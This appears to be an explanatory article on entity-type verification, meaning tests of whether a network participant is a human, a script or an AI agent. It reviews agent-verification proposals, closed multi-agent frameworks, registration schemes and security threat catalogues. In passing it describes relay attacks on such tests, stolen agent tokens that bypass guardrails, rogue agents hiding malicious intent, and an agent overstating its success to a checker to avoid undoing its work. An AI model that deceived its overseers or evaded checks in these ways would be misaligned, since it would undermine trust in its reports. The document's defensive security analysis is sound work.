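# Verifying whether a network participant is an AI agent

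## What it means to ask whether a participant is an AI agent

Entity-type verification is an attempt by a service or another network participant to establish whether a human, a script or an AI agent is acting through a connection. A script is a program that follows fixed rules. An AI agent (hereafter "agent") is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, interprets information and chooses actions over several steps. *ACAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a group at Nankai University in China, described entity-type verification as a new problem with no established solution. Several services for agents had already opened by then, including the social network Moltbook, but none had a way to check that its users were agents.

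People and scripts have shared the web for decades. Agents joined them as companies began to open interfaces for agents, but ordinary programs can use these interfaces just as well, as Xu and Li (2026) point out in *Proof-of-Agentness*. IBM's *The web's top user?* reports that by June 2026 the network company Cloudflare attributed 57.6% of HTTP requests (messages asking a web server for something) to bots. That figure doesn't measure how many agents there are, because it covers every sort of automated client, and an IBM engineer, Rynne Whitnah, attributed much of it to scrapers and search indexers.

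### Four clients on a job board

On a hypothetical job board for agents, an operator (the person or organisation that runs a client and answers for it) enrols the client with the board. The board then issues an access token that lets the client read listings and bid for paid tasks. Four clients bid to translate a product leaflet, and all of them present valid tokens.

- The typist is a person who reads the listing and writes a bid by hand.
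- The timed script downloads new listings every ten minutes and sends the same stored bid to each one that contains the word "translation".
- The bidding agent passes the listing to a language model, which decides whether the job is worth having, writes a bid and keeps track of earlier ones. Its operator started it on Monday and has not looked at it since.
- The copyist is a person who pastes the listing into a chatbot, then pastes the chatbot's answer into the board's bid form.

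The board receives four requests that look much the same, and it has no way to check whether they came from a desk or a data centre. The tokens do not help, because a valid credential proves only that a previously enrolled party presented the right material. Xu and colleagues observe that one operator can enrol a human, a script and an agent and receive identical tokens for all three.

If we classify the clients by what is acting through the connection, the typist and the copyist are humans, and the other two are a script and an agent. The line between script and agent is not sharp, because an agent is also a program, and a programmer can turn a script into an agent by giving it a language model, tools and memory. A program that only forwards text to a model and returns the reply is somewhere in between. Xu and colleagues class it as a script because it produces text but takes no action of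 its own.

Everyday usage blurs these distinctions. The Decoder's *Cloudflare CEO says the web's future is "pay to crawl"* reports Matthew Prince's view that "bot", "crawler" and "agent" mean the same thing, and that the choice of word depends on whether the speaker approves. His colleagues Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear use "agent traffic" for all non-human internet traffic in *Content Independence Day, one year on*. They also report that 52% of requests from crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare can identify are for collecting AI training data. A crawler that collects training data need not have a language model choosing its next step.

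### Who, what, for whom, and with what permission

The job board could want to know four separate things about a client: who it is (which enrolled account or key), what it is (a human, a script or an agent), whom it acts for, and what it is allowed to do.

If one translation firm registered all four clients under a single account with the same permissions, the board could fully answer three of these questions, and the answers would be the same for every client: the account is the firm's, the client acts for the firm, and it may read listings and bid. Only the answer to "what is it?" would vary, and the board's records would contain no evidence about it. Conversely, a client could prove that it is an agent and still be anonymous, with no known operator and no right to bid.

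The board may not need to care whether a participant is an AI agent. Cloudflare, in *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), argues that a website owner's real problems concern intent and behaviour, since "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans". A script that sends one sensible bid a day is less of a nuisance than a person who posts abuse. Some services do have a reason to ask, but the question has more than one meaning.

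### Three readings of "is it an agent?"

A board owner who asks whether a client is an agent might be asking what it can do (the capability reading), whether a language model is taking part (the participation reading), or whether a human is steering (the autonomy reading). Which of the four clients count as agents depends on the reading.

Xu and colleagues adopt the capability reading. They reason that a remote verifier cannot inspect a client's architecture or assess its autonomy, so the definition has to rest on what the client can demonstrate to the verifier. They score each client on three capabilities, written ⟨x, r, s⟩, where each letter is 0 or 1. Action, x, is the ability to do things such as send web requests. Reasoning, r, covers understanding ordinary language, drawing inferences and planning. Persistent state, s, is the ability to retain information between rounds of an exchange.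 An agent is anything that scores ⟨1, 1, 1⟩. The timed script can send requests and store a list of the jobs it has bid on, but it cannot reason about a listing, so it scores ⟨1, 0, 1⟩ and does not count as an agent.

The typist is the difficult case, because people have all three capabilities. Xu and colleagues therefore add a time limit that a language model can meet and a person cannot, and score any capability as 0 if the client cannot exercise it in time. The typist then scores ⟨0, 0, 0⟩. They argue that the copyist also fails, because a human at any link in the chain makes the whole chain too slow. Only the time limit separates people from agents here, so without it the typist would count as an agent. Even with the limit, a person with tools good enough to finish in time would count as one, and Xu and colleagues concede that their definition cannot exclude such a person.

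In October 2026, two of the same researchers, Xu and Li, moved to the participation reading. They look for evidence of model participation, which they define as the use of a model's output to interpret information, select an action or produce a response in the interaction at hand. Their reason is economic. A person uses time and attention to fill in a form and an agent uses computing power, but a script can send junk using almost no resources. Under this definition, the typist and the timed script fail and the bidding agent passes. The copyist also passes, because a chatbot produced the bid, even though a person submitted it.

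The answer can then depend on where one interaction ends and the next begins. A client might use a model to read one listing and then a script to send five hundred bids. If the whole visit counts as one interaction, a model took part in it, but if each bid counts separately, a model took part in at most one. Xu and Li acknowledge that a client can use a model to pass a check and then continue with a script, which spreads the cost of the model over everything the script does.

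On the autonomy reading, an agent is something that acts without a human directing the particular action. The typist and the copyist don't qualify, because they direct every bid themselves. The bidding agent and the timed script both qualify, because they can bid with nobody present. Including the script makes autonomy a poor definition of an agent, but the operators of some services still need to check for it. For example, if a board shows a warning before a binding contract, its operator needs to know whether a human is there to read it.

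| Client | Entity type | Capability, within the time limit | Model participation | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typist | Human | No | No | No |
| Timed script | Script | No | No | Yes |
| Bidding agent | Agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copyist | Human | No | Yes | No |

The bidding agent counts as an AI agent on every reading of the question and the typist on none, so the ambiguity does not matter for them. To classify the timed script and the copyist, a board has to decide what it wants. If it wants to keep out bids that take no effort to send, it has no reason to exclude the copyist. But it would need to exclude the copyist if it wants a market without people, perhaps because agents there exchange material that their operators would not show to a stranger.

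Small changes to the example also change the answers. If the bidding agent's operator approves each bid with a click, the agent has the same capabilities and the model still writes the bids, but a human now has a say in every action. The board cannot observe the click, which happens on the operator's own machine. The answer can also change during a visit. *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* (Lee and Elmore, Cloudflare) describes "hybrid" sessions that pass from human to agent and back, as when a shopper browses a store and then leaves the checkout to an automated assistant. In such a session, whether the participant is an agent can only be answered for a given moment.

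### Soundness and completeness

Whatever the reading, a test can go wrong in two ways. It can let in something that is not an agent, or it can turn a real agent away. A test is sound to the extent that it rejects participants that are not agents, and complete to the extent that it accepts participants that are. Xu and colleagues put a number on each property. They write ε for the highest probability with which a non-agent passes, and δ for the highest probability with which a genuine agent fails:

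Pr[a non-agent passes] ≤ ε  and  Pr[an agent passes] ≥ 1 − δ.

Either property is easy to achieve alone. The job board's token check always accepts the bidding agent, so it is perfectly complete, but it also always accepts the other three clients, so it has no soundness. A check that rejected everyone would be perfectly sound but have no completeness. Real tests fall in between, and a designer can usually improve one property only by weakening the other. For example, a tighter time limit stops more people, but it also stops honest agents that run on slow models or slow connections.

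The acceptable error rates depend on what share of applicants are agents. Suppose 10,000 clients apply to the board, 100 of them are agents, and the board's test errs as often as its limits allow, with an ε of 5% and a δ of 10%. The board admits 90 agents and 495 of the 9,900 others, so fewer than one in six of its members is an agent. For agents to make up half the membership, ε would have to fall to about 0.9%. Non-agents may well be in the majority on an open network, which participants from unknown operators can join without prior vetting. If they are, a modest failure of soundness does far more damage than a modest failure of completeness.

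Neither number can be interpreted until someone specifies which reading of the question the test should answer. Admitting the copyist is a soundness error if the board requires capability within a time limit, but not if it requires model participation. Two published accuracy figures for "agent verification" may therefore measure different things.

### CAPTCHA and the opposite case

Websites have been testing whether visitors are humans or programs for more than twenty years, but to confirm that they are human rather than that they are AI agents. A CAPTCHA is an automated test that humans can pass and current computer programs cannot, typically a picture of distorted letters to read and retype. Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues set out the principle in *CAPTCHA* in 2003. The test's security depends on a problem that AI has not yet solved, so anyone who writes a program with a high success rate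 on the test has also found a way to solve that problem. Xu and colleagues recount how machine learning eventually defeated the text puzzles and then the image puzzles, after which services such as Google's reCAPTCHA v3 replaced puzzles with scoring of visitors' behaviour.

A board cannot identify AI agents by assuming that any client that fails a CAPTCHA is one. A timed script fails to read the letters, but a typist with poor eyesight may fail too, and a bidding agent may read them without trouble. At best, failure is evidence that the client is not a human who can read the picture.

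The idea of a test that humans fail is older than the CAPTCHA. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) proposed an "imitation game" in which an interrogator exchanges typewritten messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He also considered the reverse, in which a man pretends to be the machine, and wrote that the man "would be given away at once by slowness and inaccuracy in arithmetic." He thought a machine could hide its arithmetic ability much more easily, because its programmer could have it make deliberate mistakes. In one of his sample dialogues, the respondent pauses for about 30 seconds and then gives the sum of 34957 and 70764 as 105621, which is 100 too low. A slow, wrong answer is therefore hardly evidence either way, since a machine can produce one deliberately. A fast, correct answer is good evidence against an unaided human,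 because there is a limit to how fast a person can calculate.

Turing's arithmetic questions would still expose the typist but not the timed script, since any script can add. Turing only had to tell a man from a machine, but the job board also has to tell agents from scripts. A test for agents therefore has to require answers faster than people can give them, on tasks that fixed rules can't solve. Xu and colleagues designed their aCAPTCHA test to exclude both people and scripts, while Xu and Li's Proof-of-Agentness challenges focus on keeping out scripts.

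Both are vulnerable to relay, as CAPTCHAs have been for years. In a relay, a participant passes a test by forwarding it to someone or something that can solve it. Bot operators, for example, pay people to solve CAPTCHAs. On the job board, the typist could forward a challenge to a language model, and the timed script could do the same with a few extra lines of code.

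## How closed systems guarantee that every participant is an agent

The job board has to check what its clients are because strangers built them. The operator of a closed deployment rarely needs to check, because that operator or an agreed group creates or admits every participant.

### Participants that the operator creates

MetaGPT is a program that turns a request for a piece of software into working code by dividing the job among language-model agents. Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *MetaGPT*, organise these agents as a small software company with a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a quality-assurance engineer. Nobody applies to join. The operator's code produces every member, and for the engineer the sequence is roughly this:

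1. The code creates the engineer as a component of the running program.
2. It gives the engineer a role, made up of a name, a profile, a goal and constraints, along with skills such as the ability to execute code.
3. It connects the engineer to a language model, which works in a loop: it reasons about the task, takes an action and looks at the result.
4. It connects the engineer to a shared message pool, where members post documents and pick up the ones that matter to their role.
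5. It gives the engineer a place in the workflow. This serves as the membership list, since it settles whose documents the engineer waits for and who waits for the engineer's.

The architect starts work when the product manager's requirements document appears in the pool, without checking that a language model wrote it. The check is unnecessary because only the product manager posts requirements, and the operator's own code connected the product manager to a model. Xu and colleagues describe agent status in such systems as "an invariant of the deployment infrastructure", meaning that the way the operator built the system guarantees it throughout a run.

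AutoGen, a more general toolkit developed largely at Microsoft Research, follows much the same sequence. Wu, Bansal and colleagues (2023) explain in *AutoGen* that a developer first defines a set of agents with roles and capabilities, then programs how they converse. Each agent has functions for sending and receiving messages and for generating replies, and it answers each message automatically unless the developer's stopping condition applies. In a group chat, a manager component picks the next speaker and broadcasts that speaker's message to the other agents. A program that the developer did not include cannot join the conversation.

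AutoGen, by Wu and colleagues, uses the word "agent" for anything that can hold a role and exchange messages. It lets a developer put a language model, a human, a tool or a mixture of these behind each agent. Xu and colleagues count AutoGen among the systems in which every participant is a genuine agent, but that is only true in AutoGen's broad sense of the word. The developer of an AutoGen system knows what is behind each member, which may or may not be a model.

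### Registration on a FIPA platform

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body founded in 1996, wrote rules for software agents long before agents were built from language models. Its *Agent Management Specification* (FIPA, 2001) sets out how an agent joins a platform. A platform has an agent management system, which keeps the register of agents, and a directory, where agents advertise their services. A message transport service carries messages between agents.

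There are three routes onto the register. The platform can create the agent itself, the agent can migrate from another platform, or it can stay where it is and register from a distance. FIPA illustrates the last route with an agent called discovery-agent, which was born on a platform at bar.com and wants to join one at foo.com:

1. The agent sends the management system at foo.com a registration request with its name and its address at bar.com.
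2. The management system checks that the description is valid and that no other local agent has the same name.
3. It adds the agent to the register, which also gives the agent permission to send and receive messages.
4. From then on, foo.com forwards the agent's messages to bar.com. If the agent wants to offer services, it makes a separate entry in the directory.

The register has fields for an agent's name, owner and current state, such as active or suspended, but no field for what kind of program it is. The directory cannot confirm this either. According to FIPA, the directory does not restrict what agents register, so it cannot guarantee that its entries are accurate.

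The platform's operator can look up which agents the platform created, as the operator of MetaGPT can. But the operator of foo.com has only the request as evidence of what discovery-agent is.

Even a platform that hosted only its own agents would guarantee little by today's standards. FIPA leaves an agent's internal design to its developer and allows the agent to draw on outside software or human users. One of its sample directory entries, CameraProxy1, offers services from a traffic-surveillance camera. A program that follows fixed rules can be a FIPA agent if it handles the standard messages correctly. Membership is therefore evidence that a participant follows the protocol, but not that it contains a language model.

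Poslad and Calisti's *Towards improved trust and security in FIPA agent platforms* describes a 1998 FIPA design for message security. A sender could mark a message's envelope as needing high confidentiality or integrity, and the management system authenticated agents with cryptographic keys. No FIPA-based system reported using this design, and FIPA later declared it obsolete. Platforms were then not required to authenticate agents, so one agent could masquerade as another. Poslad and Calisti note that an agent has a good opportunity to do this just after the other agent has crashed.

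This history is hard to reconcile with the account by Xu and colleagues, who say that FIPA's security specifications covered identity and that nobody needed to check whether a participant was an agent, because construction guaranteed it. Construction could guarantee this only for agents that a platform had made itself, and FIPA's rules expressly allowed others in.

### Advance registration by several operators

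More recent proposals for an "Internet of Agents" would connect language-model agents that belong to different operators and run on different machines. Chen, You and colleagues (2024) built a working version in *Internet of Agents*. Each agent is wrapped in a client, a program that keeps a connection open to a central server. When a client joins, it submits the agent's name and a description of what the agent can do, which the server stores in a registry. Other clients search the registry for the skills they need and invite matching agents into a group chat.

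To connect through a client, an agent has to provide a single function, `run`, which takes a text description of a task and returns a text summary of the outcome. Chen and colleagues connected two existing language-model agents, AutoGPT and Open Interpreter, this way. A program that isn't an agent, such as a currency converter that accepts and returns text, could presumably join just as easily. The design includes a security module to control which outside agents can join, but they acknowledge that their implementation makes little use of it.

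The currency converter follows fixed rules, but the client has its own language model, which reads the group chat, chooses who speaks next and rewrites each task before handing it over. To the rest of the group, the converter would look like a fluent participant with a narrow speciality. On the participation reading of "is it an agent?", the client and converter together would count as an agent.

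To test how well clients assemble teams, Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 to produce 625 tasks and 1,500 dummy agent profiles. The clients recruited 41.4% of the intended profiles exactly. None of the profiles belonged to a working agent, but the clients could still search them because the search relied on descriptions.

Xu and colleagues say that members of such networks register in advance through decentralised identifiers, which let a holder prove control of a cryptographic key. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in a survey also titled *Internet of Agents*, recommend these identifiers for authentication between domains, but Chen and colleagues' registration step calls for a name and a description. Either way, registration distinguishes participants from one another, but whoever registers a participant supplies the claim that it is an agent.

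### Four conditions

In a closed system, participants can infer that X is an agent from the fact that X is a member. Because they interact through messages, they must also infer that a message carrying X's name came from X. Together, these inferences would let the architect in MetaGPT conclude that the requirements document came from an agent. The argument depends on four conditions.

1. Only the operator creates members.
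2. Enrolment admits only agents.
3. Nobody except members can write to the channel.
4. Nobody lends or steals a member's credentials.

The first two conditions ensure that every member is an agent, and the other two ensure that every message comes from a member. The guarantee could hold without the first condition if enrolment reliably admitted only agents, whoever had built them. In practice, operators rely on the first condition because the second then takes almost no effort to meet. A developer who has just connected a member to a language model doesn't need to test whether it has one.

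#### Other people create members

Suppose the translation firm runs a closed team of agents and decides to let freelancers add their own. It registers newcomers by name and description, as Chen and colleagues do. All four clients from the job board can now join as "experienced translator of product leaflets", though only the bidding agent belongs there. The typist and the copyist can work as they did on the board, because a function that takes text and returns text doesn't restrict how the text is written. The timed script can send back a stored paragraph, and the firm may not notice until somebody reads it.

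*On Security in Open Multi-Agent Systems* describes the same change in terms of trust. In a closed environment, agents know their partners and their partners' rights, so the paper reduces the security problem to authentication, which means reliably identifying each agent. In an open environment, an agent may learn a stranger's true identity and still not know whether to trust it, so it has to decide based on the stranger's properties. Being an AI agent is one such property, and the firm's registration form collects no evidence of it.

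#### Enrolment admits something else

Closed systems are often designed to include participants that are not always AI agents. AutoGen's standard "user proxy" typically passes on whatever a person types. If the person types nothing, it executes any code in the last message and returns the output. The same participant can therefore send a human's reply on one turn and a script's output on the next, and the assistant receives both through the same interface.

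Wu and colleagues' system for solving maths problems ran autonomously with two built-in agents, but changing a single setting made it ask a person for input. In another version, several people joined the conversation. Developers can also register their own reply functions, so a participant with a language model may answer some messages by fixed rules without calling the model.

The developer chose this arrangement, so it isn't a security failure, but it misleads anyone who assumes that every listed member is an AI agent. A researcher studying the transcripts to learn how AI agents cooperate, for instance, would first have to find out which lines a person had typed.

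The condition also has to hold after enrolment. A week after registering, an operator could replace the model behind `run` with stored answers to save on model fees. The name and description in the registry would stay the same.

#### Outsiders write to the channel

Chen and colleagues observe that nearly all multi-agent frameworks run on a single device. This protects the channel by default, because an outsider would have to break into the computer to post a message.

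If an operator moved MetaGPT's message pool to a network server so that the agents could run on several machines, and forgot to require a login, a script that found the server could post a requirements document in the right format. The architect agent would then start designing whatever the document described. The membership list would still correctly show five agents, but the architect would be working from a document posted by a party that isn't on the list.

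Legitimate members also bring in outside text. MetaGPT's product manager agent can search the web, so its requirements may include a sentence from a stranger's web page. The guarantee covers who posted the document, not who wrote every line of it.

#### Credentials change hands

Suppose a developer at the translation firm saves an agent's key in a settings file and uploads the file to a public code repository. A stranger copies the key into a script, and the server accepts the script's messages as the agent's. The firm created the member, enrolled a real agent and closed the channel to anyone without a key, so the first three controls worked as intended. Once the firm discovers the leak, it can cancel the key, but it can't use the key to work out which of last week's messages came from the agent, because the script's messages carried the same key.

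Storing copies of a key in more places increases the risk that it will be compromised. FIPA's 1998 design required both the management system and the agent's owner to store keys, which Poslad and Calisti said created two places to attack instead of one.

Lending a token is probably more common than stealing one, and it can be done without ill intent. If an agent gets stuck halfway through a negotiation, an employee may log in with its token and finish by hand. The other side is then negotiating with a human, but the log attributes every message to the agent.

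### Relying on other operators' enrolment

Few organisations could build every agent they want to deal with. In a federation, each operator enrols its own members and accepts those enrolled by the others. In the arrangement Wang and colleagues describe, each domain has a gateway where its agents register. The gateway announces their capabilities to other domains and helps relay messages between domains.

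Wang and colleagues describe a factory where a production agent orders spare parts through a supplier's digital assistant, while an autonomous forklift arranges the pickup with a delivery drone. If the factory built the production agent, it knows what that agent is. It knows about the supplier's assistant only because the supplier's gateway announced it. The supplier might have a clerk answer difficult requests, or might never have used a language model for orders. To conclude that the assistant is an agent, the factory has to assume that all four conditions hold at the supplier, and it has to assume the same about the drone's operator.

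This weakens the guarantee more if the factory wants to know that every member of the federation is an agent than if it only wants to know about the supplier's assistant. Suppose, for illustration, that each operator has a 99% chance of meeting all four conditions, independently of the others. The factory can then be 99% confident about the supplier's assistant, because only the supplier's enrolment matters for it. The guarantee for every member holds only if all the operators meet the conditions. With n operators, the chance of that is 0.99ⁿ, or about 90% for ten operators and 61% for fifty. The independence assumption is doubtful, though, because operators that use the same registration software would share its faults.

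FIPA's platforms already allowed loose federation. Directories could register with one another, and a search that began in the local directory could continue through the others. An agent could therefore find a partner in a directory its own operator had never dealt with, and that directory would not guarantee the entry either.

Some newer designs organize agent registration under a central root. *ACPs* (2025), a proposal for agent collaboration protocols, arranges registration servers in a tree under a root server. Registration includes identity verification, submission of details about the agent and a compliance review. *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2026) also has a root that governs trusted registries. The architecture adds the registry's suffix to each agent's own identifier.

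The suffix is useful because it shows a recipient which registry enrolled the agent. The factory could accept agents from a registry that inspects them and refuse those from a registry that only collects forms. But the root vets the registries, while the registries deal with the agents. If a registry's compliance review doesn't cover what produces an agent's replies, oversight of the registry can't supply that evidence.

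*Planet as a Brain* (2025) proposes a looser structure for its network of "AgentSites". Independent servers host the agents, the network can have more than one registry, and each server decides where to register. The proposal relies on registries to help discover malicious agents, but this wouldn't expose a script that behaves well. Free choice of registry also means that an operator who wants to hide what it is running can pick the registry with the weakest checks. If that registry accepts any description an operator submits, being registered doesn't show that a participant is an agent.

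## Why multi-agent security models do not ask about type

An operator who accepts members that other people enrolled can no longer assume they are all agents. A warning about this would normally appear in a threat model, which describes who might attack a system and why, what the attackers can do, and what the system should still guarantee during an attack. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) explains that engineers use threat models to choose defences and judge whether they are adequate. *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats against AI agents from the software security non-profit OWASP, breaks threat modelling into four questions: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what will we do about it, and did we do it well enough?

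### How an assumption removes an attacker

The answer to "what are we working on?" limits the answers to "what can go wrong?". Suppose the translation firm describes its system as a team of AI agents that share translation work. Four people could then cause trouble:

- The forger has no key and sends the team fake messages.
- The thief steals an agent's key and sends messages in that agent's name.
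- The cheat enrols a real agent and instructs it to overcharge.
- The typist fills in the enrolment form, receives his own key and translates leaflets by hand.

The firm's engineers will probably consider the forger, the thief and the cheat but overlook the typist, because he is a member and they have described every member as an agent. Nobody has weighed the risk he poses and decided to accept it. The defences against the other three don't stop him, because his signatures are valid, nobody has reported his key stolen, and his prices are fair.

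Every threat model leaves out some threats, because engineers who tried to defend against everything would never finish. A bank's engineers, for example, usually assume that attackers can't break standard encryption. Assuming that all members of a network are agents is just as reasonable while the operator creates the members, but it becomes a problem if nobody revisits the assumption when outsiders start to join.

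Xu and colleagues claimed in March 2026 that no existing system includes entity-type verification in its security model. They write that in proposals for an Internet of Agents, a non-agent posing as an agent is "outside the adversary's capabilities by ...". They do not blame the designers because, in their account, entity type was not a security concern until humans, scripts and agents began to share an open network. To their knowledge, they were the first to identify it as one.

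The evidence is mostly a comparison of ten existing mechanisms, from access tokens to Visa's protocol for shopping agents. According to the comparison, each verifies something other than whether the client is an agent. Threat catalogues, which list known or expected attacks, provide a separate test of the claim because they show what security specialists worry about rather than what systems check.

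The typist uses his own name and key, and his work is decent. A catalogue covers entity type only if one of its entries would apply to him.

### Impersonating a particular agent

OWASP's guide lists 17 threats, of which identity spoofing and impersonation seems closest to what the typist does. OWASP defines it as exploiting authentication to pose as AI agents or users and act under false identities. In one of its scenarios, a rogue agent copies the style and decisions of a legitimate agent to gain access. In another, an attacker performs sensitive actions under a colleague's identity so that the colleague gets the blame. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (Raza, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025), a survey of trust and security in systems of language-model agents, states explicitly that impersonation means pretending to be "a specific agent or user". The typist isn't pretending to be anyone specific, so he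 isn't an impersonator in this sense.

Another OWASP scenario comes closer to the question of type. An attacker finds an agent's long-lived access token in misconfigured cloud storage and uses it to act as the agent across a company's services. The attacker may well be a person with a script, in which case a non-agent is posing as an agent. OWASP notes that the attacker bypasses the agent's conversational interface and guardrails. Guardrails constrain what an agent does, so they have no effect when somebody uses the token without the agent.

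But OWASP's concern is that an unauthorised person has the token. The thief keeps access until the company revokes or replaces it, whether the thief uses it personally or to run another AI agent. OWASP also recommends using a second model to profile each agent's behaviour and flag deviations. This might expose a thief who takes over partway through, because the behaviour could change, but it would not expose the typist, who has been typing since he enrolled and has no earlier behaviour to deviate from.

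MAESTRO, a threat-modelling framework for AI agents, divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying models up to a marketplace where agents meet users and other agents. At the marketplace layer, *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) defines agent impersonation as malicious actors deceiving users or other agents by impersonating legitimate AI agents. The actors could be people or scripts, so if "legitimate AI agents" means agents in general, the definition could cover a malicious person posing as an agent. The more natural reading is that the attacker copies a particular existing agent, as in OWASP's entry.

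Another of Huang's entries fits better, although its name does not mention impersonation. It covers inaccurate descriptions of an agent's capabilities, which can lead other participants to misuse the agent or rely on it too much. An operator who lists the timed script as an "experienced translator" has given such a description. However, Huang attributes the harm to a wrong understanding of "the AI", so he assumes there is one. The entry also depends on what the participant can do, so it does not cover the typist if his listing promises good translations by Friday and he delivers them.

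### Rogue agents, human attackers and unknown clients

OWASP's guide defines a rogue agent as a malicious or compromised AI agent that operates outside normal monitoring. The shorter top-ten list that OWASP (2025) published in December also includes rogue agents, and associates them with misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes them as agents that act maliciously while appearing legitimate. All of these descriptions assume that the intruder is an AI agent hiding its intentions, so they do not cover the typist, who means no harm but is not an agent.

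In its advice on rogue agents, OWASP notes that cryptographic attestation, a way to prove which program is running, does not yet exist for language models, so it recommends controlled hosting environments, regular adversarial testing, and monitoring of inputs and outputs instead. Controlled hosting offers the same guarantee as a closed system, and it is little use to an operator whose members run on other people's machines.

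OWASP's catalogue includes people under "human attacks on multi-agent systems", in which attackers exploit delegation and trust between agents. For example, an attacker passes a request back and forth between agents that depend on each other until the system grants access as though the request had already been approved. The attacker can do this without joining as an agent. In the scenario with "impersonation" in its title, the attacker compromises the agents that verify identities, so that one AI falsely vouches for another.

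Multi-agent security models come closest to mentioning scripts in material on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI agents to tools. MAESTRO's *Case Studies*, part of an independent playbook based on the framework, includes a threat called client impersonation, in which an attacker poses as a legitimate MCP client. MAESTRO's *MCP Integration*, from the same playbook, explains that this can happen when a server doesn't authenticate its clients, because any process that can connect to the server can then use its tools. Those processes include scripts, but the weakness is the missing authentication. If the server requires a key, a script can still connect once its operator has registered it.

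### Catalogues written to find gaps

OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applied the foundation's list of threats to systems in which several agents coordinate. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) proposed 17 further classes of threat in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, ten of which they judged absent from the original guide and seven only partly covered. Most of the 17 concern agents that reason badly together, collude, or drift from the task a person gave them.

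One class, "trust misuse between legitimate agents", covers a participant that deceives others without stealing an identity. For example, an agent might overstate its success on a task to the agent checking the work, to avoid having to undo what it did. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt therefore recognized that a properly enrolled member can mislead the rest, but they had in mind a lie about the quality of work. Their class on social engineering mentions "bots or humans" as spreaders of AI-generated messages, and treats the two alike because the effect on the victim is the same. The 12 "blindspot vectors" listed in MAESTRO's *Threat Taxonomy* do not include type either.

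The omission is most surprising in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, because Schroeder de Witt and colleagues try to anticipate attacks that have rarely been seen so far, and they treat any entity that can affect a society of agents as relevant to security. Yet their definition of a multi-agent system includes only autonomous AI agents as members. Under this definition, people can use the network, run it, attack it or be harmed by it, but they cannot be members. None of the ten categories in the paper's threat overview concerns a member that is not an agent.

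The paper touches on the difference between people and agents in two other places. When describing attackers, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest recording how far agents act independently and how far a human directs them, since this affects how unpredictable and far-reaching an attack can be. They also report that most current deployments give agents the credentials of a person or of a general service account. When an agent uses a person's credentials, its actions appear in the logs as that person's, which is the reverse of the typist's situation. They treat this as a problem of attribution, because an investigator can't establish which agent did what, and they call for identity systems designed for agents. Such a system would give the typist an agent's identity if he asked for one and nobody checked whether he was an agent.

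The catalogues can reasonably leave out participant type because they classify threats by the damage done, not by who or what causes it. Xu and colleagues warn that an impostor could gain other agents' trust, disrupt the delegation of tasks and inject false information. A genuine AI agent could do all of this too, and OWASP has entries for false information between agents, abuse of delegation and exploitation of trust. These entries also cover a human who poses as an agent and spreads false prices. The catalogues miss only the participant whose sole fault is not being an agent, which is a narrower gap than Xu and colleagues suggest. It matters only to a service that depends on its members being agents.

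### Older systems that let strangers in

Researchers were designing multi-agent systems open to other people's agents long before language models. Most of those "agents", like the ones on FIPA's platforms, would count as scripts today. The designers could not assume they had built every participant, so they needed some other basis for trust.

#### Judging conduct

Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt's *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems* (2006) introduced FIRE, a method by which an agent decides how far to trust a possible partner. It combines the agent's own experience of the partner, reports from others who have dealt with it, references that the partner supplies, and rules about roles. Each rating concerns one aspect of one interaction, such as quality or punctuality, and runs from −1 to +1. To turn its own ratings into a trust value, the agent takes a weighted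 average in which older ratings count for less:

T = Σ ωᵢvᵢ / Σ ωᵢ, where ωᵢ = e^(−Δtᵢ/λ).

Here vᵢ is a rating, Δtᵢ is its age, and λ controls how quickly it loses weight. Suppose a customer sets λ so that a rating loses half its weight every five days. A translator received −0.4 for quality five days ago and +0.8 today. The trust value is (0.5 × −0.4 + 1 × 0.8) / 1.5 = 0.4, so the customer is mildly inclined to hire the translator again.

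This calculation does not depend on what the translator is. The typist would get good ratings for good leaflets, while the timed script would get bad ratings for its stored text and lose its customers. FIRE therefore removes the participant that disappoints people without anyone having to identify it as a script.

FIRE's rules about roles could refer to type. A customer might write a rule that AI agents usually deliver on time, which would give them some trust in advance. FIRE would apply the rule, but somebody else would have to establish which participants were AI agents.

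Judging participants by their conduct is a poor substitute for checking their type when the harm they do doesn't affect their ratings. If the typist copies down confidential material that passes between agents, his customers will still rate his translations highly. FIRE was built to choose good partners, and it can do that without checking type.

#### Checking roles

An electronic institution is a set of enforced rules for a market or other organised activity. The designers of electronic institutions deliberately admitted people and software to the same system. A well-known early example reproduced the fish auction in Blanes, on the Catalan coast, where the price of a lot falls until a buyer accepts it. *On the Formal Specification of Electronic Institutions* (Esteva, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues, 2001) describes such systems in terms of roles, scenes and norms. A role might be buyer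 or auctioneer. A scene is a conversation with a fixed protocol, such as the sale of a lot. Norms set out obligations that carry over from one scene to another, such as paying for what one has bought.

Esteva, Rosell and colleagues' *AMELI* (2004) showed how to enforce these rules on participants whose inner workings the institution does not control. The institution assigns each participant a governor, a piece of software through which all the participant's messages pass. When a buyer tries to bid, the governor passes the bid to the auction only if a buyer may bid at this point in this scene. A person who clicks a button and a program that calculates a price can send the same bid, and the governor applies the same rule to both.

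In a descending-price fish auction, a program can react to the falling price faster than a person, so a bidder's type might well affect who gets the fish. But it doesn't affect whether the bid is valid or whether the buyer has to pay. The institution can control what participants may do without establishing whether they are people or programs.

#### Counting participants

Reputation systems are easy to cheat if one party can open many accounts. An operator could register ten translators and have nine of them praise the tenth. John Douceur of Microsoft Research named this problem in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which distinguishes entities, the parties that really exist, from identities, the names they use on a network. In a Sybil attack, one entity uses many identities to pass as many entities.

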